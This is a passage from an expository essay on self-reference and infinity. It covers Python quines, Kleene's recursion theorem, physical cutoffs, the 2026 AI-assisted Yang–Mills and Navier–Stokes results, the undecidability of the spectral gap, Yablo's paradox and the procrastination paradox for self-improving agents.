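Royce thought that a self, if completely expressed, would be a system of this kind, but that our moment-to-moment mental life is not. Dedekind had used the mind to prove that infinite sets exist. For every thought s I could have, there is the further thought that s can be an object of my thought. This pairs all my possible thoughts with only some of them, so there must be infinitely many.

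The argument against finite self-knowledge concludes that a finite reasoner, by contrast, cannot contain a complete model of itself. Such a model would represent every part of the reasoner, including the model itself, so it would have to contain a model of the model, and so on. Each model is smaller than the one before, and a finite reasoner eventually runs out of parts.

This reasoning is correct for maps, where every detail of the land needs its own detail on the map. But a complete description can be much smaller than the thing it describes. The phrase "a thousand zeros" has 16 characters, yet it completely specifies a string of a thousand. So the pigeonhole principle doesn't by itself rule out a finite system that contains a full description of itself.

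### A program that prints itself

The obvious way to write a program that prints its own text runs into Royce's problem. The program would be an instruction to print a certain text in quotation marks, and that text would have to include the instruction, the quotation marks and everything between them, including a further copy of the text. A quine avoids this. Here is one in the programming language Python:

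```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a short text under the name s. In this text, %r marks a blank, \n stands for a line break, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The text is a template for the whole program, with a blank where the template itself belongs.

The second line fills the template's blank with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. The first line of the output is "s = " followed by the quoted template, and the second is "print(s % s)". The output is therefore identical to the program, character for character.

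Where a second copy of the template would go, the template has only the two characters %r. The nesting stops after one level because the program uses the same text twice, once as a template to fill in and once as the material that fills it. Gödel constructs his sentence in the same way, by putting a formula's code number into that formula's own blank. The program is 40 characters long, and the stored text is only 20.

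Printing is just one thing a program can do with its own text. The next program stores its text under the name "me" and then counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

It prints 67, its own length. We could replace the last line, and the matching part of the template, with any other computation on "me". This is an instance of Kleene's recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any computable procedure Q that takes a program text and an input, there is a program e that, for every input x, gives the same result as Q applied to e's own text and x. In the programs above, the instructions appear twice, once as code and once in the template, so a long program would only roughly double in length.

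John von Neumann had a similar idea for machines that build copies of themselves. His design has a working machine and a tape that describes it. The machine follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the tape and gives the new machine the copy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces the existence of such machines to Kleene's theorem.

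The same technique can produce endless nesting from a finite set of tiles. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) constructs a set of square tiles with coloured edges that simulates itself. The tiles form large square blocks that fit together as single tiles do, so the blocks form still larger blocks, and so on without end in a complete tiling of the infinite plane. Each block carries out a computation that has access to its own program.

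### Replica, description and simulation

"A complete model of itself" can therefore mean at least three things, and finiteness affects them differently.

A **replica** is a part that matches the whole piece by piece. Hilbert's hotel, the finished Koch curve and Royce's map all contain replicas of themselves, and no finite system does.

A **description** of a program is a text that determines every detail of the program. A finite program can contain its own description, as the 40-character quine does, but it has to be long enough to hold the template and the instructions for using it.

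A **simulation** follows a program's run step by step. Suppose a program stops after T steps and simulates its entire run in that time. It needs at least one step to start the simulation and at least one more for each of the T steps it simulates. Then T is at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. A program can simulate part of its own run, but each nested simulation covers fewer steps than the one containing it, much as the details of the Koch curve get smaller. If a program simulates itself at a tenth of its own speed, then after a million steps the simulated program has completed 100,000 steps, the program simulated inside that one has completed 10,000, and the sixth simulated program has completed one.

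Unlimited time doesn't make a full simulation possible either. A program that tries to simulate its whole run before it answers will never answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the same endless loop for two agents that each try to run the other. The ideal programs of computability theory don't contain replicas of themselves either, because their texts are finite even though their memory is unlimited. So a program with unlimited time and memory still has neither a replica nor a full simulation of itself, and the paradoxes can't depend on its having one.

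Self-referential proofs need only a description of the thing they refer to. In the argument that FairBot cooperates with itself, the formal system uses FairBot's source code to derive □p → p. FairBot never has to run a copy of itself, because a proof can establish what a program will do without going through every step.

*Embedded Agency* gives another example, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. As with IndignationBot, a proof would lead the agent to take the $5, which would make the sentence true. By Löb's theorem the sentence is therefore provable, so an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. The agent and its surroundings are two programs of finite length that refer to each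 other by quining.

A quine reproduces its own source code but not the Python software or the computer that runs it. A complete description of a physical machine, including the current position of every atom, may well be too large to fit inside the machine. Zhang and colleagues point out that a language model able to modify itself completely would need a description of its parameters and of the mechanisms that run them, though not necessarily a literal copy of every parameter. They find no evidence that current models have access to such a description. These limits matter for engineering, but the proofs above are about programs and require only the source code.

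### Settling for a rough self-model

Perhaps an artificial agent could get by with a rough model of itself, as people do. *World-models containing self-models*, a post on an online forum, describes a learning system that plans by predicting the effects of its actions. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the task. The system has learned which state follows from each state and action, but not that this action will prevent it from choosing later ones, so it keeps making plans it cannot carry out. The post proposes adding a second model that predicts the next state from the present state alone. This model learns the system's own behaviour as one more regularity in the world.

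A reply to the post points out that the system loses the ability to work out in advance whether a feature of its source code affects the outcome, because the second model leaves out the source code. The system has to run that part of the code and observe the result.

Even an agent whose model includes its complete source code will often have only a rough idea of what it is going to do. Suppose, as another reply does, that an agent considers every hypothesis of up to l bits and runs each for up to t steps. The agent takes about 2^l × t steps, but a hypothesis about the agent itself has only t steps to predict all of them. With l = 20, that is about a millionth of the time the agent uses.

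Leaving out detail avoids some self-reference pathologies, but not all of them. A rough model is often good enough, and an agent that never reasons from its own code will not derive the $5 proof. But *Embedded Agency* imagines someone trying to map the route of an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. Suppose the map shows only whether the road will pass north or south of a certain hill. It contains no map of itself, and it will still be wrong whichever side it shows.

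## Continuum physics: infinities that a smallest scale removes, and some that leave a trace

Many physical theories treat space as a continuum, with no smallest distance, and some of them give infinite answers to sensible questions. Physicists have long removed such infinities, usually with a cutoff, which is the smallest length (or the largest size) at which they still trust the model. If the self-reference pathologies resemble these infinities, a cutoff should remove them too. But infinite models in physics respond to a cutoff in several ways, and one of these models encodes the halting problem.

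### The energy of a point charge

An electric field stores energy. At a distance r from a charge e, the field strength is e/(4πε₀r²), where ε₀ is a constant, and each unit of volume holds ε₀/2 times the square of that strength. The total energy outside a sphere of radius r centered on the charge is therefore e²/(8πε₀r). This energy doubles whenever r halves, so a point charge, with r = 0, has infinite field energy. Since energy has mass, a point electron would be infinitely heavy.

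Any cutoff makes the energy finite, but not necessarily realistic. The energy of the field more than 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres from an electron, a distance comparable to the size of a proton, accounts for the electron's entire mass. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁸ metres, the field's energy would account for 1,400 times that mass, and collision experiments have found no sign of structure in the electron even at that distance.

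Renormalization is a procedure for removing the dependence on the cutoff. An electron's measured mass is the sum of a "bare" mass, which the electron would have without its field, and the field's contribution. Nobody can take the field away, so only the sum is observable. Physicists choose a cutoff, set the bare mass so that the sum equals the measured mass, and calculate other quantities. In a renormalizable theory, adjusting a few constants this way is enough to ensure that predictions for distances much larger than the cutoff hardly change when the cutoff gets smaller.

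In the classical theory, a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁸ metres requires an absurd bare mass of about minus 1,400 electron masses. In quantum theory, short-lived pairs of electrons and positrons (their positively charged counterparts) surround the electron and smear out its charge, so the field's contribution to the mass grows only with the logarithm of 1/r. Even with a cutoff at the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to fail, the field contributes less than a fifth of the electron's mass.

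The energy is finite at every cutoff, however small, so the infinity is an artifact. But the logarithm has measurable effects. The same pairs partly screen the charge, which makes the electric force stronger at very short range than the everyday formula predicts. Its strength, expressed as a pure number, is about 1/137 at ordinary distances and about 1/128 at 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. If we extrapolate the simplest formula for electrons and light alone, the strength becomes infinite at roughly 10⁻²⁹³ metres. Many physicists therefore suspect that this theory has no continuum version, although its predictions are among the most accurate in science. It would then be an approximation without a matching ideal system, like Norton's growth law for bacteria.

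### Yang–Mills theory: a continuum limit that exists

Yang–Mills theories generalize electromagnetism. The best-known one describes the strong nuclear force, whose carriers, unlike particles of light, act on each other. This makes the force weaker at short distances instead of stronger, which suggests that the cutoff can shrink to zero in this theory without trouble.

The cutoff here is a grid that replaces space and time with finitely many points a fixed distance apart. Every quantity in the theory then becomes an ordinary integral with a definite value. For decades nobody could prove that these values approach those of a genuine theory as the spacing goes to zero and the grid grows to fill all space-time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI proof, checked in Lean, that such a theory exists in four dimensions. The proof covers "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which contains the force carriers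 but no quarks.

A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is the one people wanted. A committee of five outside experts examined the second question. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on.

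Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the proof establishes only "weak existence", which relies on compactness. The sequence 0.9, −0.99, 0.999, −0.9999, … illustrates the idea. It doesn't converge, but since it stays within bounds, some selection of its terms must, and here every other term approaches 1 while the rest approach −1. A compactness argument likewise finds a limit for some selection of ever finer grids, without establishing that every selection gives the same limit or what the limit is like. Woit points out that the official statement of the prize problem, Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, excludes such a solution unless further arguments establish properties of the limit. (Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that statement, is also on the committee.)

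Woit's objection is mainly about whether the result deserves half of a Millennium Prize. For the question about idealization, it matters more that ever finer grids do lead to a theory in continuous space-time. This means that the continuum itself does not make the theory meaningless.

The other half of the prize problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November 2026. Solving it requires a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a positive mass, so that any disturbance of empty space takes at least some fixed amount of energy. Computer simulations on finite grids have long shown such a gap, but this isn't enough, because a sequence of positive gaps can approach zero, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … does.

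### What the blow-up proofs establish

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws to a fluid that nobody can compress:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and f is an external force per unit of mass. The term (u·∇)u describes how the flow carries its own motion along. This can concentrate the motion, while viscosity spreads it out. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could concentrate so much that its speed became infinite in finite time, which is called blow-up.

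They learned in the autumn of 2026 that it can. The Euler equations in the table are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. All four results were obtained with heavy use of AI.

| Date (2026) | Who proved blow-up | Equations | External force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | Euler | smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | smooth |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu | Euler | none |
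| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | none |

**With a force.** *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the first Navier–Stokes result, with a formal proof in Lean. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) gives a precise version. A force sets a fluid at rest in motion. The force acts only within a bounded region and stays smooth even at the moment of blow-up. The total kinetic energy stays bounded, but the highest speed at time t is at least c(1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where c is a positive constant and 0 < δ < 1/200, so the highest speed grows without bound as t approaches 1.

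The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, with a core that shrinks as it spins faster (described briefly in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). On its own, this vortex does not satisfy the equations with a smooth force, because it leaves a stress that becomes infinite. Lei and Ren's readable account of the proof, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), explains how small, rapidly oscillating pulses cancel this stress on average. Successive corrections then leave only a smooth force.

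Many specialists considered the force a loophole. The official prize problem allows one, but most researchers wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up by itself. In September Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that three mathematicians had shown that OpenAI's blow-up disappears when the force is removed. Lei and Ren show, however, that with a suitable initial flow the force can be made smaller than any positive bound. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) adds that forces that cause blow-up lie arbitrarily close to every smooth force by some measures of distance, but not by stricter ones.

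Alpöge and Buckmaster's result in November removed the need for an outside force. Their fluid starts with a smooth flow that is zero outside a bounded region, as *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) notes, and then blows up. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the theorem also covers a periodic box, where fluid that leaves on one side re-enters on the opposite side.

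The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the pair first built an approximate solution numerically and then used rigorous estimates to show that an exact one lies nearby. The Lean proof, about 600,000 lines long, takes the numerical solution as given. Faisal reports that as of 20 November the pair had published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the numerical solution, with the file to follow.

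The solution is "discretely self-similar", meaning that the core of the flow repeatedly returns to its earlier shape, smaller by the same factor each time. If each step halves the width, it also doubles the speed, and the next step takes a quarter of the time. Infinitely many steps therefore fit into a finite time, since 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … equals 4/3. Like the Koch curve, the flow contains the same pattern at ever smaller scales, but the copies appear one after another instead of side by side.

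### Why a real fluid does not follow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the average motion of enormous numbers of molecules, and they are reliable only for regions that contain many of them. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* states that the proof would imply, at least theoretically, that the laws of physics break down under certain conditions, but these equations are not fundamental laws.

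A rough calculation for water shows when they stop applying. Water's viscosity ν is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second. In a self-similar blow-up, a core of width w has a speed of roughly ν/w and a time of roughly w²/ν left before the singularity. The constants depend on the flow, so the figures below are only orders of magnitude.

| Width of the core | Speed | Time until blow-up |
|---|---|---|
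| 1 centimetre | 0.1 millimetres per second | 100 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | 1 millimetre per second | 1 second |
| 1 micrometre | 1 metre per second | 1 millionth of a second |
| 1 nanometre | 1,000 metres per second | 1 trillionth of a second |

A cube of water one nanometre wide contains only about 33 molecules, too few for "the velocity at each point" to mean much. A speed of 1,000 metres per second is also close to the speed of sound in water, about 1,500. Water compresses noticeably at such speeds, and the equations hold only for a fluid that doesn't compress. So they fail about a trillionth of a second before the speed they predict becomes infinite.

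The infinite speed is an artifact, since no fluid with a smallest scale has it. But the growth before the cutoff is not an artifact, because the equations hold for nearly all of the range between the first and last rows of the table, over which the speed rises ten-million-fold and the width halves about 23 times. The fast core carries little energy, because its volume shrinks faster than the square of its speed grows. The proofs do not address whether anyone could prepare a real fluid precisely enough to follow such a path.

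### Tao's machine made of fluid

Years earlier, Tao had proposed a way for a fluid to blow up that is even closer to self-reference. In a 2014 paper, he proved blow-up for a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations. The modification replaces the term (u·∇)u with an average of similar terms that still conserves energy. Any proof that the real equations never blow up must therefore use more than conservation of energy and a few general estimates.

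In Tao's solution, energy stays at one scale for a while, then almost all of it moves in a short burst to a smaller scale, where the process repeats. The wait is essential because if energy leaked away steadily, it would spread over many scales at once, and viscosity would have time to dissipate it.

For the real equations, Tao imagined a computer made entirely of moving fluid, with jets and vortices as its logic gates. It would be programmed to copy itself, as John von Neumann's self-copying machine does, but at a smaller scale. It would then transfer nearly all its energy to the copy and switch itself off.

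Suppose each replica is half as wide as the machine that built it and receives all of that machine's energy. It contains an eighth as much fluid, so the fluid moves √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. The fluid also has half as far to go, so the replica finishes in about 18 per cent of the time. If the first machine takes an hour, the whole infinite sequence takes about an hour and 13 minutes. Viscosity smears out a structure half as wide in a quarter of the time, but the machines' working time shrinks faster than that, so viscosity has less effect in each generation.

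In water, the series would soon stop. If the first machine is a centimetre wide and its fluid moves at a metre per second, after seven halvings the replica is less than a tenth of a millimetre wide and its fluid moves at about the speed of sound. Even if compression didn't stop the series there, after 23 halvings the replica would be about a nanometre wide and contain about 33 molecules, too few for their flow to work as a computer.

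In the 2026 proofs, the flow descends endlessly to smaller scales without a computer. Tao (2026) describes how Alpöge and Buckmaster do this for the forced Euler equations, building on a method of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They repeatedly add small, fine ripples to an existing flow, which amplifies them exponentially until they take over, just in time for the next, finer set. In the unforced Navier–Stokes solution, the flow turns into a smaller copy of itself.

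Tao's machine makes a copy of itself at half the size in every generation. The copying needs only a finite program, but the halving can't continue once the machine approaches the size of its molecules. A smallest scale ends the series, as it ends Royce's series of maps, without preventing a machine from copying itself at the same size.

### Melting ice and permanent magnets

Physicists can show that no finite sample of ice has a perfectly sharp melting point, although ice at normal pressure seems to melt at exactly 0 °C. The properties of a sample in equilibrium follow from the sum Z = Σ e^(−E/kT) over all its states, where E is the energy of a state, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Each term is positive and changes smoothly with temperature. For a finite sample, the sum and its logarithm are therefore also smooth, and the quantities derived from them cannot jump. A sharp jump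 can arise only with infinitely many particles.

A finite sample instead changes over a range of temperatures. As a simple model, suppose N water molecules are always either all ice or all liquid. From the measured heat of melting, the odds of liquid against ice are then about e^(N(T − T₀)/103), where T₀ is the melting point and the temperatures are in degrees. The table shows how far the temperature must rise for the chance of liquid to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

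| Number of molecules | Width of the transition |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 degrees |
| 10,000 | 0.045 degrees |
| 1 million | 0.00045 degrees |
| 3.3 × 10²² (one gram) | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees |

Real samples are more complicated, because ice and water can coexist and very small crystals melt at lower temperatures. But the model still shows why the infinite idealization works. No thermometer could detect the width of the transition in a gram of ice. The exact jump is an artifact of the idealization, but finite samples still melt suddenly, as Butterfield's distinction between the limit and the behaviour before it would lead us to expect.

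Below a certain temperature, the magnetization of an infinite magnet can point up or down forever. In a finite magnet, heat will eventually flip it, so over a long enough time it averages to zero. For a tiny magnetic grain, the typical wait for a flip is about 10⁻⁹ × e^(B/kT) seconds, where B is the energy needed for a flip and is proportional to the grain's volume. If B is 25 times kT, the grain flips about once a minute. At the same temperature, a grain with 2.4 times the volume flips about once in 3.6 billion years. Strictly speaking, permanent magnetism exists only in the infinite model, but the larger grain is permanent for practical purposes.

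### A question that no algorithm can answer

In the cases so far, a finite system either lacks the infinite behaviour or approximates it closely, and physicists can calculate how closely. The last case comes from quantum materials and involves the spectral gap, a more general version of the mass gap. The spectral gap is the difference between a quantum system's lowest possible energy and the next one. Physicists call a material gapped if this difference stays above some fixed positive value as the system grows, and gapless if the energy levels crowd together above the lowest one. The two kinds of material behave quite differently at low temperatures.

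Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015) that no algorithm can always tell whether a material has a spectral gap. Their materials are square lattices of identical particles, each of which has a fixed, finite number of states and interacts only with its nearest neighbours. The input is a finite description of these interactions. Every material they consider has either a clear gap or none, so the difficulty doesn't come from borderline cases.

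The proof builds a computer into the material. The interactions favour a pattern of larger and larger square frames, much as coloured edges can force tiles into larger and larger blocks. Within each frame, the lowest-energy state encodes the run of a program, for as many steps as fit in the frame. The digits of one interaction strength specify the program's input. If the program stops, the energy of every sufficiently large frame changes slightly. In a large lattice these changes add up until they determine which of two arrangements has the lowest energy, one with a gap or one without. An algorithm that could determine whether the material has a gap could therefore determine whether the program ever stops, which would solve the halting problem.

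For any finite lattice, the gap is computable. If each particle has d states and the lattice has L × L particles, the possible energies are the eigenvalues of a matrix with d^(L²) rows, and standard methods find them to any desired precision. The calculation is enormous, since even with d = 2 and L = 10 the matrix has about 10³⁰ rows, but it is finite. So far, then, the undecidability seems to be an artifact of infinite idealization, because the undecidable question concerns only the infinite lattice and any particular sample is finite.

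### Small lattices that mislead

However, the difficulty returns when physicists use small lattices to learn about large ones. They routinely calculate the gap for L = 4, 6, 8 and so on, and extrapolate. Suppose an algorithm could compute, from a material's description, a size beyond which the material's behaviour no longer changes in kind. We could then find out whether the material was gapped by calculating the gap for lattices of that size and a little beyond. No such algorithm exists, because the spectral gap problem is undecidable. Any algorithm that computes a bound for every material will therefore set it too low for some, whose behaviour changes at a larger but still finite size.

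In *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (2018), Johannes Bausch, Toby Cubitt and colleagues constructed lattices whose lowest-energy state changes at a threshold size. Below the threshold, each particle has its own definite state. Above it, the lowest-energy states are what physicists call topological states, in which the particles are entangled across the whole lattice and no measurement of a small region can tell the states apart. Adding one row of particles can cause this change even if the temperature, the interactions and any external field stay the same.

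In the smallest example, each particle has six states and the threshold is a 15 × 15 lattice. As the number of states per particle increases, the largest threshold grows faster than any computable function. The reason is again the halting problem. Small programs can run for a very long time before they stop. For the standard class of simple Turing machines, the longest run that stops takes 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five. If we could compute a bound on these numbers for every number of states, we could decide whether any program stops by running it until it stopped or passed the bound.

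The gap is therefore no longer undecidable when the lattice is finite, since we can calculate it in at most a known, though enormous, number of steps. But finite lattices also change abruptly at definite sizes, and these changes would occur even if nothing infinite existed. We know from the undecidability of the infinite model that no general algorithm can bound how large a lattice one must study to find them.

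This considerably weakens the analogy with physics. The halting problem remains in a finite material as a limit on extrapolation, whereas the examples of point charges and fluids would suggest that it disappears. An infinite model can reveal a problem in finite systems that a study of small ones would miss.

Cubitt and colleagues designed their interactions for the proof, and nobody has found a natural material that behaves this way. A threshold may also be too large for any sample in the observable universe to reach, in which case the change affects nothing that exists. But the 15 × 15 example has only 225 particles, and Bausch and colleagues proved that the effect withstands a certain amount of heat, so an experiment could in principle observe it.

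## Paradoxes that need an endless sequence

Some puzzles fit the argument from idealization. They arise in a sequence with no last member and disappear if the sequence has one, however long it is. A philosopher devised the best-known example for a different purpose, to argue that a paradox can resemble the liar without self-reference.

### Yablo's list

Philosophers long blamed the liar paradox on circularity, and many thought that banning self-reference would be a safe, if drastic, remedy. Stephen Yablo, in *Paradox without Self-Reference* (1993), objected that even a total ban would not be enough. His example is an endless list of sentences S1, S2, S3 and so on, each of which is the claim that all later sentences are untrue, so no sentence is about itself or an earlier one.

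Suppose some sentence S_n is true. Then all the sentences after it are untrue, including S_(n+1). But every sentence after S_(n+1) also comes after S_n and is therefore untrue, which is what S_(n+1) states. So S_(n+1) is both true and untrue, which is impossible, and no sentence in the list can be true. But then all the sentences after S1 are untrue, so S1 is true, which is a contradiction.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Yablo Paradox*, Yablo had already published the list in 1985 but did not think it very important. The logician Saul Kripke, who had wondered in 1975 whether an endless descending series of languages could cause trouble, helped change Yablo's mind.

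If the list has only its first three sentences, nothing comes after S3. Logicians count a claim about all the members of an empty collection as true, so S3 is true. S2 is the claim that S3 is untrue, so S2 is untrue. S1 is the claim that S2 and S3 are both untrue, so S1 is also untrue, since S3 is true. Nurgalieva and Vilasini (2025) point out in *Any theory that admits a Wigner's Friend type multi-agent paradox is logically contextual* that the same reasoning works for a list of any finite length n. The last sentence is true and all the others are untrue.

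In Roy Sorensen's variant, each student in an endless queue thinks that at least one student further back is thinking something untrue. This is just as paradoxical as Yablo's list. In a finite queue, the last student is wrong because nobody stands further back, which makes everyone else right.

In any finite version of Yablo's list, only the last sentence is true. The tenth sentence, for example, is untrue in every list with more than ten sentences, so it is also untrue in the limit, and the same goes for every other sentence. The limit property is therefore that all the sentences are untrue. But the infinite list cannot have this property, because every sentence would then be true. This contradiction does not occur for any finite n. That is the first of the four outcomes, so the contradiction is an artifact, like the spontaneous motion of the endless row of masses and springs.

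### How much infinity the paradox needs

To produce the contradiction, the list must be endless and each sentence must be about infinitely many others. Suppose instead that each sentence states only that the next six are untrue. We can then make every seventh sentence true and the rest untrue. Six untrue sentences follow each true one, as it states, and each untrue sentence has a true one among the next six. The same method works with a million in place of six.

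The general reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is the compactness theorem of propositional logic, by which a collection of finite sentences is consistent if every finite part of it is. In any finite part of such a list, we can assign truth values one by one, starting from the last sentence.

One might try to get around this by passing the information along a chain. *New Remarks on Yablo Like Structures* (2023) examines an attempt that adds helper sentences, where X_n says that S_n is untrue and X_(n+1) is true. X_n then seems to amount to "S_n and all later S sentences are untrue", although it is about only two sentences. S_n becomes the claim that S_(n+1) is untrue and X_(n+2) is true. But the paper shows that this version is not paradoxical, because every sentence of both kinds can be untrue. Each X_n is untrue because X_(n+1) is untrue, which is untrue because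 X_(n+2) is, and so on. The paper calls this a "procrastination branch".

Even for the original list, ordinary logic does not yield a contradiction from the infinitely many separate conditions of the form "S_n is true if and only if all later sentences are untrue". A proof has finitely many steps, so it can use only finitely many of these conditions, and any finite number of them can hold together. If a proof uses the first thousand, for example, we can let S_1001 be true and the first thousand sentences be untrue.

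It nevertheless has no model over the ordinary numbers. Its models contain non-standard numbers, which satisfy the usual axioms of arithmetic but come after all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on. A sentence at one of these extra positions can be true and make all the sentences at ordinary positions untrue, much as the last sentence in a finite list does to those before it.

To derive a contradiction, Yablo's argument needs a general statement that covers every n at once. Although the list of sentences is infinite, a finite reasoner can write this statement in one line and derive the contradiction in a few more, so limits on time and memory don't prevent the contradiction. Yablo's paradox therefore doesn't fit premise 2 of the argument from idealization, which describes the pathologies as results about unbounded reasoners.

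### Is the list circular?

If Yablo is right that the list involves no self-reference, then we can learn little from its dependence on infinity about the paradoxes that do. Graham Priest argued in 1997 that the list is circular. To state the general condition in arithmetic, we need a formula Y(x) that means "no number greater than x satisfies this formula". Priest points out that this formula refers to itself in the same way as the liar sentence.

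The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the observation but doubts that it explains much, because every formula of this type in arithmetic, even a harmless one, is a fixed point in the same technical sense. One can also avoid the formula by making S1 an infinitely long sentence, "S2 is false and S3 is false and S4 is false …", and so on for the others. Priest had already objected to such constructions on the grounds that no finite reasoner draws a conclusion from infinitely many separate premises, and that we know every S_n is untrue only because one uniform proof covers them all.

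*Yablo without Gödel* (Zhang and Halbach, 2016) derives Yablo's paradox without the diagonal lemma. The derivation needs only the principle that "s" is true if and only if s, and an ordering that is serial (every item has a later one) and transitive (if b is later than a and c is later than b, then c is later than a).

These two conditions also connect Yablo's list with the liar. In a finite collection where every item has a later one, repeatedly moving to a later item eventually leads back to an item already visited. By transitivity, that item comes after itself, so its sentence refers to itself. In the simplest case, a single item comes after itself, and its sentence is "This sentence is untrue". Yablo's derivation works for this ordering too. It requires a sequence with no last member, and such a sequence can either go on forever or loop.

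### Loops of sentences

Suppose that n sentences form a loop, and each is the claim that the next one is untrue. With two sentences there is no paradox, because S1 can be true and S2 untrue, or the other way round. With three sentences there is a paradox, because S1 cannot consistently be either true or untrue. If S1 is true, then S2 is untrue, S3 is true, and S1 is therefore untrue. If S1 is untrue, then S2 is true, S3 is untrue, and S1 is therefore true.

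Each step round the loop turns a value v into 1 − v. After an even number of steps the value is v again, so either value is possible, and the sentences don't determine which. After an odd number of steps v must equal 1 − v, as for the liar, so neither value is possible. A loop of 1,000,001 sentences is therefore as paradoxical as a loop of three, while a loop of a million is consistent.

Some of the sentences can instead be claims that the next one is true. Such a step leaves the truth value unchanged, so a loop is paradoxical exactly when it has an odd number of "untrue" steps. In an example from Nurgalieva and Vilasini, Alice says that Bob is lying, and Bob says that Alice is telling the truth. This loop has two sentences but only one "untrue" step, so it has no consistent solution.

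The table gives the number of consistent ways to assign truth values. A zero means that the arrangement is paradoxical.

| Arrangement | Each sentence: "The next sentence is untrue" | Each sentence: "All later sentences are untrue" |
|---|---|---|
| Line with an end | 1 | 1 |
| Endless line | 2 | 0 |
| Loop with an even number of sentences | 2 | 0 |
| Loop with an odd number of sentences | 0 | 0 |

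(The last sentence of a line with an end counts as true in both columns, because there is no further sentence that could make it untrue. In a loop, every sentence comes later than every other and also later than itself.)

Making the line endless creates a paradox only in the right-hand column, while closing it into a loop with an odd number of sentences creates one in both columns. This contradiction occurs in loops of every odd size, so it belongs to the second outcome and doesn't depend on infinity.

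A finite collection of sentences can be paradoxical only if it contains a loop of reference. Without a loop, we can start with the sentences that refer to no others and assign truth values step by step until every sentence has one. For infinite collections, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a widespread conjecture that every paradoxical pattern of reference contains either a loop or a structure like Yablo's. Researchers have confirmed this for some classes of infinite patterns but not for all. In *Further Comments on Yablo's Construction*, Schlechta (2025) proves a related result that every paradoxical loop-free pattern meeting certain conditions contains Yablo's pattern.

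The philosopher Roy Cook developed a method for converting a loop into an endless list. Applied to the liar, it produces Yablo's list. Applied to the loop of three, it produces a list in which S1 is the claim that S2, S5, S8 and so on are all false, S2 is the same claim about S3, S6, S9 and so on, and each later sentence follows the same pattern. This list is paradoxical, like the loop of three. The list for the loop of two has two consistent solutions, as that loop does. In these examples the infinite list replaces the loop, so forbidding infinite lists would leave the original paradoxes in place.

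### A button that nobody presses

An agent can also fail to complete a task by relying on an endless line of successors to do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem, the procrastination paradox, in a 2013 technical report. Fallenstein and Soares use it in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) to examine how an AI system could justify rewriting itself.

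The agent's only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice the next day, with the same source code. It presses the button unless it can prove that someone will press it later.

The agent reasons, "Suppose I don't press the button today. Tomorrow I will either press it or have a proof that somebody will press it after that. If I have a proof, its conclusion is true. So somebody will press the button either way, and I can leave it today." The same reasoning applies every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

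The argument depends on the agent's trust in its successor's proofs. Standard set theory cannot justify that trust, so an agent that uses it does not find the argument and presses the button on the first day. A single theory that trusted itself to this extent would be inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem. But the agent can use a different theory each day. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories, each of which proves that everything the next one proves is true. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but prove some false statements. An agent that uses them one after another can prove every day that somebody will press the button, even though nobody ever does.

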